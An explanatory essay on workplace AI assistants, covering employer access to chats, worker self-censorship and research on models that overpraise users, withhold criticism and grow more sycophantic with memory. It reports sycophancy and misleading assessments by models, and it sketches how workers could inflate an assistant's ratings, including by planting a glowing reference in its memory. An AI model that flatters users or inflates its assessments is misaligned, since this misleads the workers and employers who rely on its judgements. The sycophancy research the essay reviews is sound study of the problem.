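In a survey published in April 2026 by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, only 7% of those currently working said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored their work, and 70% said it had not. Almost everyone surveyed (94%) thought workers should know. In September, Cawley (2026) reported a similar demand for disclosure in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI*.

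The 70% presumably includes people whose employers don't use AI monitoring and so had nothing to disclose, which means it isn't the share of workers who are secretly monitored. The AFL-CIO campaigns for stronger rules on AI at work, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the disclosure figure is very low given that the major assistants all come with the tools described above.

Some of these workers may have received a notice without remembering it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they explain the employer's access when someone sets up a work account. The notice comes from the developer, so a worker who clicked through it could truthfully answer that the employer had disclosed nothing. A warning in the chat itself is harder to forget. Gemini will warn people who open a temporary chat that administrators may still be able to see it, according to ProPakistani's *Google Tightens Control Over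 Gemini Conversation Data* (2026).

### What happens when an algorithm watches

There seems to be no published experiment on how people write to an assistant when they know their employer can read the conversation. The closest evidence comes from four experiments comparing surveillance by an algorithm with surveillance by a person (Schlund and Zitek, 2024, *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*).

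In Studies 2 and 3, participants recruited at a university joined a video call and worked in groups to think of themes for a theme park. After three minutes, each group received a message saying that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The message came from either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", which was really an account the researchers had created. Participants then had five minutes to think of attractions on their own.

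| | AI watching | Person watching |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2: criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Study 2: ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| Study 3: criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| Study 3: ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Study 3: sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.91 | 4.61 |

Study 2, with 157 participants, had an obvious flaw because the research assistant entered the call and spoke, while the AI feed stayed throughout and sent text. Study 3, with 117 participants, corrected this by having both stay on the call and send the same kind of written message. People watched by the AI still produced 20% fewer ideas and felt less free to act as they wished (d = −0.70). The difference in criticism was also significant, but it came from seven of the 60 people in the AI group.

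Schlund and Zitek interpret the lower output as resistance to a loss of autonomy. Their analysis supports this explanation for the complaints but not for the lower output, because in Study 3 people's sense of autonomy did not predict how many ideas they produced. Some may have found the AI's message distracting or wrong. One participant in Study 2 objected that it "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". Neither study included a group that worked unwatched, so it is also possible that the AI had no effect and the person's presence made people try harder.

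In Study 1, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI (2.81 versus 3.32) and a stronger desire to resist, for example by gaming the system (3.54 versus 2.93). This is weaker evidence because the two occasions could differ in many other ways.

Study 4 is the most relevant to assistants because it varied the purpose of the monitoring. The researchers asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. They told some participants that the analysis would evaluate their performance and others that it would give them feedback to help them develop.

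| Purpose and measure (1 to 7) | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Feedback: autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Evaluation: intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Feedback: intention to quit | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was feedback, the algorithm's disadvantage disappeared. It scored slightly better than the person, though that difference could be due to chance. The purpose also mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person was watching. Changing it from evaluation to feedback lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points under the algorithm, while the gap between algorithm and person under evaluation was only 0.28 points and not quite significant. Participants were predicting their reactions to an imaginary job, so these results don't show any change in actual calls or sales.

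A work assistant can help a worker during a conversation, and the employer can use the same conversation to evaluate the worker months later. If the result carries over to assistants, which nobody appears to have tested, workers would accept the help more readily when they were confident that their conversations would never be used to evaluate them.

### When people think an AI can predict them

People may also change their behaviour because they think an AI already knows what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

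Participants in the main studies saw two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The participant then chose, knowing that the contents could no longer change.

| The AI's earlier prediction | Take only Box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $4 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

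Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either row. But in the first study, 41% of people took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had set the contents. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. Some people gave up the dollar even without a prediction, so the AI's apparent effect was the additional 15 to 30 percentage points.

Across the two studies, about 43% of people in the AI groups took only Box B, so the average loss was 43 cents. That loss is 10.7% of the $4 they could have had if the AI always predicted Box B alone, and 42.9% of the $1 they could have had if it always predicted both boxes.

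The AI made no real predictions, and the researchers gave no information about its accuracy. Participants in the second study still guessed that it was right about 62% of the time. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't fully explain their choices. Naito and Shirado suggest that the one-box group treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted.

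Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is a mistake. But even someone who accepts it should take Box B alone only if they think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If p is the AI's accuracy, taking Box B alone pays an average of 3p dollars, and taking both boxes pays p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. At the typical participant's estimate of 62%, those averages are $1.86 and $2.14, so that estimate was too low to justify giving up the dollar on either view.

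The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In a third study, people read about situations such as a job interview, and 27% made the equivalent choice when an AI had predicted their behaviour, compared with 37% when a human expert had and 11% when there was no prediction. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In a fourth study, one group played five rounds with an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. By the last round, 31% still took only Box B, about twice the share in the earlier random condition.

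Some workers might similarly avoid a question because they assume the assistant can tell what kind of employee they are, even if their manager never looks at the chat. This is speculation. Unlike the participants, who could not change what was in the box, a worker who asks a question adds it to the record, so caution at work may be sensible.

### The question nobody asks

Suppose a worker doesn't understand a term in a spreadsheet, and asking the assistant would save time worth $30 to the worker. But there is a 5% chance that a manager will take the question as a sign of incompetence and withhold a $1,000 bonus. The expected loss is $50, so the worker doesn't ask. The worker would ask only if the chance were below 3%, the point at which the expected loss equals the $30 benefit.

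Workers decide whether to ask based on their own estimate of the chance, which may be far from the truth. If the real chance is 0.1%, the question should cost the worker only $1 on average, but someone who believes it is 5% will still not ask. If 1,000 employees each skip one such question a week, they lose time worth $30,000 a week, even if nobody at the company opens a conversation.

The worker could also ask on a private account. Suppose the employer has a 1% chance of finding out, which would again cost the worker $1,000. Asking on the private account is then worth $30 − $10 = $20 to the worker, compared with nothing for staying silent and a loss of $20 for asking on the work account. The employer benefits from the answer but loses control of any company data the worker pasted in.

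In a survey that Udinmwen (2026) reported in June in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using AI tools that their employer had banned. The survey doesn't establish that they did so to keep their employer from reading their conversations. Some may prefer a tool that the company doesn't provide, or fear the penalty that colleagues impose on people who use AI at all.

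Workers who stay on the company account can change what they write. The following changes are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for any of them.

- A worker may pretend to know more than they do. "What is a pivot table?" becomes "Confirm the best pivot table layout for this data." The assistant then assumes knowledge that the worker lacks and gives a less useful answer.
- A worker who has sent a client the wrong figures may fix the problem alone, because asking for help would create a dated record of the mistake.
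- A worker may add sentences meant for a manager, such as a reminder that they had spotted a risk before anyone else. A reader who later judges the worker from the transcript would be reading a performance, much as applicants describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to judge them.

Illingworth is similarly cautious. He has never put anything personal into his institution's Copilot, and he describes his messages on Teams, Microsoft's chat program, as "dry to the point of dullness", though he says he has no evidence that anyone reads either. Keeping personal matters out of a work assistant doesn't harm the employer, and OpenAI itself recommends a separate account for them, but it does harm the employer when workers also hold back questions about the job.

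Pressure to use AI can make the problem worse. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had said leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. If an employer rewards high usage and can also read the chats, the safest strategy for workers is to send many prompts that reveal nothing. The employer would then see high usage, but workers would not be getting help with the things they don't understand.

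### Whose side the assistant is on

The employer usually pays for a work assistant, and its agreement with the developer governs the account, even though the assistant may seem to the worker like a patient colleague. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* tells workers that Anthropic's consumer terms and privacy policy do not apply and refers them to the account's Primary Owner for details of the agreement. OpenAI's notice says much the same. The worker therefore has no direct say in the terms that determine who else may read their conversations.

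The developer has reasons to please both employers and workers. Letting employers read conversations helps sell the product to legal and security departments, which may refuse to approve a tool they can't audit. But the assistant is less useful if workers are afraid to tell it what they don't understand, and a developer that charges by use also loses money when they use it less.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for their models that address this conflict. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lets a business restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against their basic interests. Whatever the business's instructions, Claude should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests, and it should refuse to help with clearly illegal acts against them, such as unauthorised data collection. OpenAI's Model Spec generally gives a business's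 instructions priority over a user's, but its 2025 versions rule out instructions to manipulate users against their interests.

Both sets of rules appear to forbid an assistant from posing as a confidential coach while secretly scoring each worker's competence, even if the employer tells it to, because this would deceive the user. They offer much less protection if a manager exports a month of conversations, opens a new chat and asks for a rating of the employee. The manager is then the user, and the worker is a third party. Under the constitution, Claude should consider third parties' interests, but its commitments to users are stronger. Neither document applies to a manager who reads the transcripts without AI.

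The ban on unauthorised data collection doesn't settle much either, since an employer that manages the account will often have legal authority to collect the chats. It is also unclear whether an assistant should warn a worker who starts describing a serious mistake. A warning would be in the worker's interest, but the assistant usually doesn't know who at the company can read the chat or what the employer does with it. If the worker asks directly, an honest assistant can say that the employer may have access and suggest checking with the administrator. These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and the models may not always behave that way.

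### Making it safe to ask

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but a vague notice may make workers more nervous. "Your administrator may be able to access this conversation" is accurate, but the worker with the spreadsheet can't tell from it whether the risk is 5% or 0.1%. An employer could instead publish how often it opens conversations and why. If it reports that its lawyers opened the chats of 12 of its 5,000 employees last year, the worker can see that the risk was about 0.24%. Even if all 12 had lost a $1,000 bonus, the expected loss would be $2.40 a year, far less than the $30 the question is worth.

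Aggregate reports let an employer learn how staff use AI without ranking individuals. OpenAI's report on the kinds of task people do with ChatGPT omits groups of fewer than ten from one of its charts. Microsoft lets administrators set a minimum group size for its Copilot dashboard. It also offers an export with one row per person and the identities removed, and says that managers with access only to their own team's data cannot run it.

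Minimum group sizes may not hide an individual's data when groups overlap. If ten people send an average of 50 messages and the same ten plus a new colleague send an average of 52, the totals are 500 and 572, so the new colleague sent 72. Even if names are removed from individual rows, a colleague who knows that only one person was away in April can still identify that person's row. Aggregation also doesn't keep conversations private if the employer can request the transcripts separately.

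Giving workers access to their own records would help them correct mistakes. Since July 2026, workers on some Claude Enterprise plans have been able to see their own usage by default, and OpenAI shows ChatGPT Enterprise users how much of their credit budget they have spent. Neither figure would help a worker rebut a claim that their questions revealed incompetence. They would need the conversations and a list of who had opened them. The employer may currently hold a fuller copy than the worker does, since it can keep chats the worker has deleted, and members of a ChatGPT Business workspace can't export their own data. Workers in the EU can request a copy under data protection law, but being able to see the record later does little to reassure someone deciding whether to ask the assistant a question.

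The most direct way to deal with that fear is to separate coaching from rating. The employer would promise not to use conversations with the assistant in appraisals, promotions or layoffs, and would judge people on their finished work instead. Schlund and Zitek's Study 4 supports the idea, but its participants accepted what the researchers told them about the purpose. Real employees may be harder to convince. Some at Amazon did not believe the company when it said token counts wouldn't affect their reviews.

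The promise is more believable if managers have no way to break it. An employer could let only a few legal and security staff read messages, forbid them to pass anything to managers outside a formal investigation, and allow an employee representative to inspect the access log. The products already provide part of this. In ChatGPT Enterprise, for instance, an ordinary administrator cannot grant access to messages. Usage reports need the same restrictions. Google suggests using its figures to find people who might benefit from training, but an administrator who downloads the figures can just as easily send them to those people's managers.

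Separation deprives the employer of evidence that might reveal a serious problem, such as a nurse who repeatedly asks how to calculate a routine dose. An exception for immediate danger, theft or harassment would cover the worst cases, but it has to be narrow. If it also covers "performance concerns", the worker with the spreadsheet must again guess whether the risk is 2% or 5%.

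## Assistants that overrate the people they work with

An employer that promises not to use a worker's conversations with an assistant in appraisals could still ask the assistant to rate the worker. The request makes some sense, because the assistant may have processed more of the worker's drafts and questions than any manager has read. But developers train assistants partly on users' approval, which can reward flattery, so the assistant may overrate the worker who uses it.

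Flattery is hard to recognise from the words alone. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user proposed a paper on sycophantic AI, and Gemini 3 Pro called it "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". The topic may well be timely, even though the praise sounds like flattery. Praise of a user is sycophantic when it exceeds what the contribution and the user's expected ability warrant, so measuring sycophancy requires estimating both.

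### Measuring excess praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, subtract the praise a contribution warrants from the praise the assistant gives. A language model classifies any praise in each sentence of the reply as praise of the person, the process or the outcome, and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. "That's correct" gets a low rating and "That is a brilliant insight" a high one. For each kind of praise, the praise given, P, is the sum of these ratings.

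The warranted praise, W, depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and the quality expected from that user, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = 3.22 / (1 + e^(1.34 − 4.23 × (V − E)))

The excess is P − W, or zero if the reply contains less praise than the contribution warrants. The final score is a weighted sum of the excesses for the three kinds. The researchers fitted the numbers in the formula to their own judgements of whether each of 1,000 replies contained too much praise.

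Suppose a senior engineer and a trainee submit the same mediocre design, and the assistant sends each of them two sentences of praise, with intensities of 0.6 and 0.4. The inputs below are invented, but the formula comes from the researchers.

| | Senior engineer | Trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the design (V) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected quality (E) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Praise warranted (W) | 0.15 | 1.55 |
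| Praise given (P) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Excess | 0.85 | 0 |

The same reply is flattery for the engineer but fair encouragement for the trainee. The weights for the three kinds of praise range from 0.15 to 0.33, so the engineer's reply would get a final score between 0.13 and 0.28. The researchers trained the measure to score excessive replies above 0.05.

A reply can pass this test and still be useless as a rating. If the engineer's design were worth 0.9 and the trainee's 0.2, each would exactly meet expectations and warrant the same praise, 0.67. But an employer setting pay needs to know that one design was much better than the other.

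### Which work attracts flattery

Vennemeyer and colleagues paired invented users, from a five-year-old to a professor, with contributions of varying quality. These included answers to maths, chemistry and economics questions, moral arguments, and empty statements such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In each of the 13,200 test cases, the contribution appeared either alone or followed by "What do you think?"

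| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive, contribution alone | Excessive, with "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Asking for an opinion increased excessive praise from all four models. The last two columns should average to the overall rate, and they do for every model except GPT-5.4. Its two columns average about 11%, so one of its three figures is probably wrong.

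Excessive praise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies to moral arguments, compared with 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral arguments and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. The moral arguments had no answer key, unlike the chemistry and economics questions. Plenty of office work, such as a strategy memo or a letter to an upset client, has no answer key either.

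The models mostly overpraised insight. They called a contribution nuanced, original or profound in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model. They did so excessively in 17.2% to 43.0% of all replies, so nearly all of this praise was undeserved. Praise for achieving something, such as solving the problem, appeared in 13.0% to 22.9% of replies but was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%.

The measure agrees fairly well with people. Given one reply that the researchers considered excessive and one they considered acceptable, it scores the excessive one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 when asked to judge directly and 50% for guessing. When two experienced American schoolteachers who knew nothing about the method made the judgements instead, the measure agreed with them 84% of the time.

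People also disagree about what counts as excessive praise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers who labelled the replies agreed at 0.74, the two teachers at 0.58, and teachers and researchers at 0.45. The contrast between subjects is therefore more reliable than the exact rates. When the researchers judged a sample by hand, they found excessive praise in 29.6% of Claude's replies to moral arguments and 17.0% of its replies to maths problems. The figure for moral arguments was well below the automatic one.

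Newer models vary widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on messages that called for correction or resistance. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Agreement is different from praise, but the range suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy a great deal.

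### The user's own work and a stranger's

Researchers can detect flattery without deciding how much praise is right by showing a model the same material twice, once as a stranger's and once as the user's own. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, did this with 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", then sent each post again as an ordinary message from a user.

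In one post, a juror hid that he knew the defendant and pushed for a conviction. A model called the juror's actions highly unethical, but when it addressed him as the user, it said only that it "might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection. Across the posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical judgements when it addressed the user directly, and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. The models became harsher much less often, and Claude never did.

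The comparison changed both whose story it was and whether the models were asked to evaluate it. They were asked only when the story was a stranger's, and even a blunt friend may not judge a story unasked. An employer who wants a rating would ask for one in both cases, so the gap might be smaller.

The posts also concern conduct, not the quality of work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models gave more favourable feedback on work when users claimed to have written it. The benchmark *Syco-bench* includes a similar test, which credits an idea to the user or to someone else. It also measures whether models side with the user in an argument, copy the user's position or play along with delusions. Models' results on the four tests are only weakly related, so an employer can't assume that a model that contradicts its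 users will also grade them fairly.

### What memory adds

A work assistant may also have a stored profile of the user and a long history of conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong.

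| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

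For three of the models, a short profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference. An employer could remove that instruction before asking for a rating.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across their 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to cause the problem, since a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced agreement, while one that revealed a person's life and views raised it by about 2 points.

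Memory can also make a model more accurate. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), correct stored information led models to fix 72% to 87% of their initial mistakes on moral questions and 38% to 43% on scientific ones. Sycophancy dropped sharply when the stored conversation showed the user admitting an error. This could penalise honesty at work, because an assistant may give frank ratings to workers who admit mistakes to it and flattering ones to those who never do.

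No model in these experiments had to score an employee after months of working with them. The most extreme praise comes from the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), where chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Those users are not typical, and the logs don't show whether long conversations increased the praise.

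### What flattery does to people

Flattery can change how people rate themselves. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues report three experiments in which people talked with a chatbot. The experiments had 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 participants, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Some participants discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, others did so with one that questioned them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

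The chatbots that affirmed people's political views made them more certain of those views and more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The experiments didn't test whether participants became worse at judging a particular piece of their own work, which a self-assessment at work requires.

Participants also thought the affirming chatbots were unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. If the same happens at work, an employee whose assistant has praised them for months may see a manager's accurate but less generous appraisal as unfair.

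In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments, 2,405 participants read or received advice about a personal conflict. Those with a sycophantic adviser felt 25% to 62% more strongly that they were in the right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives.

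Telling participants that the advice came from an AI didn't protect them, and neither did making the AI sound less friendly. These results are about whether someone behaved well, so they don't show that an assistant will overrate work such as a spreadsheet. But an employee who asks an assistant about a quarrel with a colleague may come away less inclined to settle it.

### When inflation changes who gets ahead

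If an assistant overrates all workers by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, as it does when job applicants all adapt equally to an AI judge. For example, suppose an engineer's work is worth 7 out of 10 and a counsellor's is worth 6. If the assistant overrates both by one point, they score 8 and 7, and the engineer still ranks higher.

| | True worth | Both overrated by 1 | Overrated unequally |
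|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Counsellor | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

When the assistant adds 0.1 points to the engineer's score and 1.5 to the counsellor's, the counsellor ranks above the engineer. The order changes whenever the difference in inflation, here 1.4 points, exceeds the engineer's true lead.

The numbers are invented, and the share of replies with excessive praise can't be converted directly into rating points. But the contrast between chemistry and moral reasoning makes this direction of error plausible, because engineers can often test whether what they build works and counsellors usually have no such test. Few employers would rank engineers against counsellors, but many divide a bonus budget between departments.

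Inflating everyone's score by the same amount still matters when a fixed score triggers a bonus. It also matters near the top of the scale, where someone who deserves a 9 and someone who deserves a 10 would both get a 10.

Assistants can differ in how generously they rate the same work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed the same 117 research papers. Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. If two teams use different assistants, their ratings could depend more on the assistant than on the quality of their work.

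Models can also treat people in the same job unequally, because their praise varies much less than the quality of the contributions warrants. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved. From the lowest group to the highest, the warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while the actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Users in the lowest group got about ten times the praise they had earned, and those in the highest got less than a quarter of it. An assistant that rated workers this way would hide the difference between a good year and a poor one, which would benefit workers who had a poor year.

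### Who gains, and how to steer the rating

When only the worker sees an inflated rating, it encourages the worker and gives the developer a satisfied customer. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. But the worker may be worse off later, when a manager gives a 6 to work that the worker never improved because the assistant rated it 8.

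If only the employer sees an inflated rating, the worker can't enjoy the flattery but can still gain a promotion or bonus at a colleague's expense. The developer might also gain, because high ratings suggest that staff work well with its product, though there is no evidence that this incentive influences the ratings.

If both the worker and the employer see the ratings, they will probably correct mistakes in only one direction, because workers have good reason to dispute a rating that is too low and little reason to report one that is too high. Suppose an assistant rates five people one point too high and five one point too low, so its average error is zero. If the five underrated workers get their scores corrected, the average error for the ten becomes half a point in the workers' favour. The employer may also regret the high ratings if it later dismisses someone for poor performance, because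 that person could produce favourable assessments from the employer's own software.

A worker could get a higher rating without lying. Just asking "What do you think?" raises the rate of excessive praise, and mentioning a bad week might do the same. When Li and colleagues told the models that the user had been lonely, the models withheld critical judgements an average of 12.9 percentage points more often. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy. Sounding closed to criticism may also help. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

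Claiming expertise is a less certain tactic. On maths, chemistry and economics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave praise in 67.7% of its replies to the least able users and about 51% of its replies to the most able, so an expert might get less praise for the same answer. But a model asked for a score out of ten might treat the claim as evidence of ability. The experiments on praise don't show which effect would be stronger.

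Asking for a reference could be a more effective way to influence an assistant's rating, because readers expect references to be positive. A worker could ask the assistant to draft one, correct it until it was glowing, and leave it in the assistant's memory. If the employer later asked for a rating, the assistant might treat the reference as independent evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the memory experiments give employers a reason to check what an assistant has stored before relying on its opinion.

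### Grading the work without its author

The most direct remedy is to stop using the worker's own assistant to grade their work. The employer would remove the worker's name, job title and comments from a piece of work and give it to a model with no memory of the worker. That model could tailor its grade only to the person requesting it, who should avoid hinting at the answer they want.

Small cues can affect a model's ratings even when the model has never dealt with the worker. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that presenting the same content as coming from named people lowered AI judges' average ratings of the final answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that the stated seniority of a program's author biased the people reviewing the code, so human graders need the same precautions.

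Blind grading removes a reason to flatter but doesn't guarantee a correct grade. When Li and colleagues presented the Reddit posts as a stranger's, Claude judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 94% of them and Qwen 2.5 in only 58%, so at least one of the models misjudged many posts. A fresh model may also favour text written by a language model, though it doesn't always. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave human and AI essays almost the same average score, while AI markers generally scored the AI essays lower.

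Hiding the author's identity also removes useful context. A grader who sees only the finished report can't tell whether the worker had two hours or two weeks, or how much of the report the assistant wrote. The employer could supply the deadline without identifying the worker, but someone would have to look at the drafts to find out who did what.

A grade is easier to check when the rubric ties it to evidence. With a criterion like "Identifies the main cost and gives a source for it", the grader can look for both in the text, and the worker can point to them in an appeal. A vague criterion like "Shows strategic insight" makes it easy for a model to give the kind of praise that models overuse. Rubric wording also matters in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. The rubric that emphasised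 supportiveness, which rewarded replies that validated the user's views, produced 6 percentage points more inappropriate agreement.

Employers can also compare new work with samples of known quality. Suppose experienced staff agree that two old reports are worth 6 and 8, and the model gives them 7.5 and 8.5. One point on the model's scale then corresponds to two real points, so a new report that the model rates at 8 is worth about 7. But the correction also magnifies random errors. A half-point error in the model's score becomes a full-point error in the corrected score. Grading the report several times and averaging the results would reduce the random error, but not a bias that affects every attempt.

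The employer needs separate samples for each kind of work, because a correction based on engineering reports would leave most of the counsellor's inflation in place. It should also test whether the description of a worker changes the grade. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) used a suitable method, generating feedback on the same 600 school essays while changing only the description of the student in the prompt.

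Several graders are better than one if they make different mistakes. A panel of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code would have given the 117 papers an average of about 4.2, and no single model's leniency would have determined the result. But the same panel must grade every worker, or scores will depend partly on which models did the grading.

### Honest without being harsh

An employer might prefer to keep the assistant and tell it to stop flattering. Naveed and Fain tried a moderate version of this with GPT-5.4-mini. They told their "objective" assistant to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed it towards a wrong answer, its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to flatter.

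The researchers then assigned people to one of four versions of the assistant. In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from the assistant. People found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the ordinary model.

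The more objective assistant's feedback didn't lead to detectably better emails when a newer model graded them from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant the writer had used. With about 50 people per version and such short emails, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, it gives developers little commercial reason to make assistants more objective, since users liked that version less and their emails weren't detectably better.

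An assistant told to be tough could underrate people instead. If it had to find three faults in everything, it would find three in an excellent report, and a worker might waste a day fixing things that were fine. It could also be unfair between jobs, because a critic can always question something in a counsellor's notes, while an engineer can reply that the program passed its tests. The measure of sycophantic praise wouldn't detect any of this, because it counts too little praise as zero excess. An employer would need the samples of known quality to notice that good work was scoring too low.

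There is also a good case for encouragement when the purpose is to help someone learn. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that praise from an AI can raise people's confidence in their abilities in the short term, but that repeated excessive praise can make them overconfident and less aware of their mistakes. In the psychological research that Vennemeyer and colleagues review, praise for how someone worked tends to go with greater persistence, while praise for being clever can make people's self-worth depend on success.

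A coaching assistant can encourage a worker about their progress and still assess the work accurately. If a trainee's letter to a client deserves a 5, the assistant could point out that the second draft fixed the missing dates, that the refund is still buried in the last paragraph, and that the letter isn't ready to send. A trainee who has struggled with the letter all morning may need the first comment to act on the other two. If the employer also wants a score, it can give the finished letter to a separate grader who never sees the encouragement.
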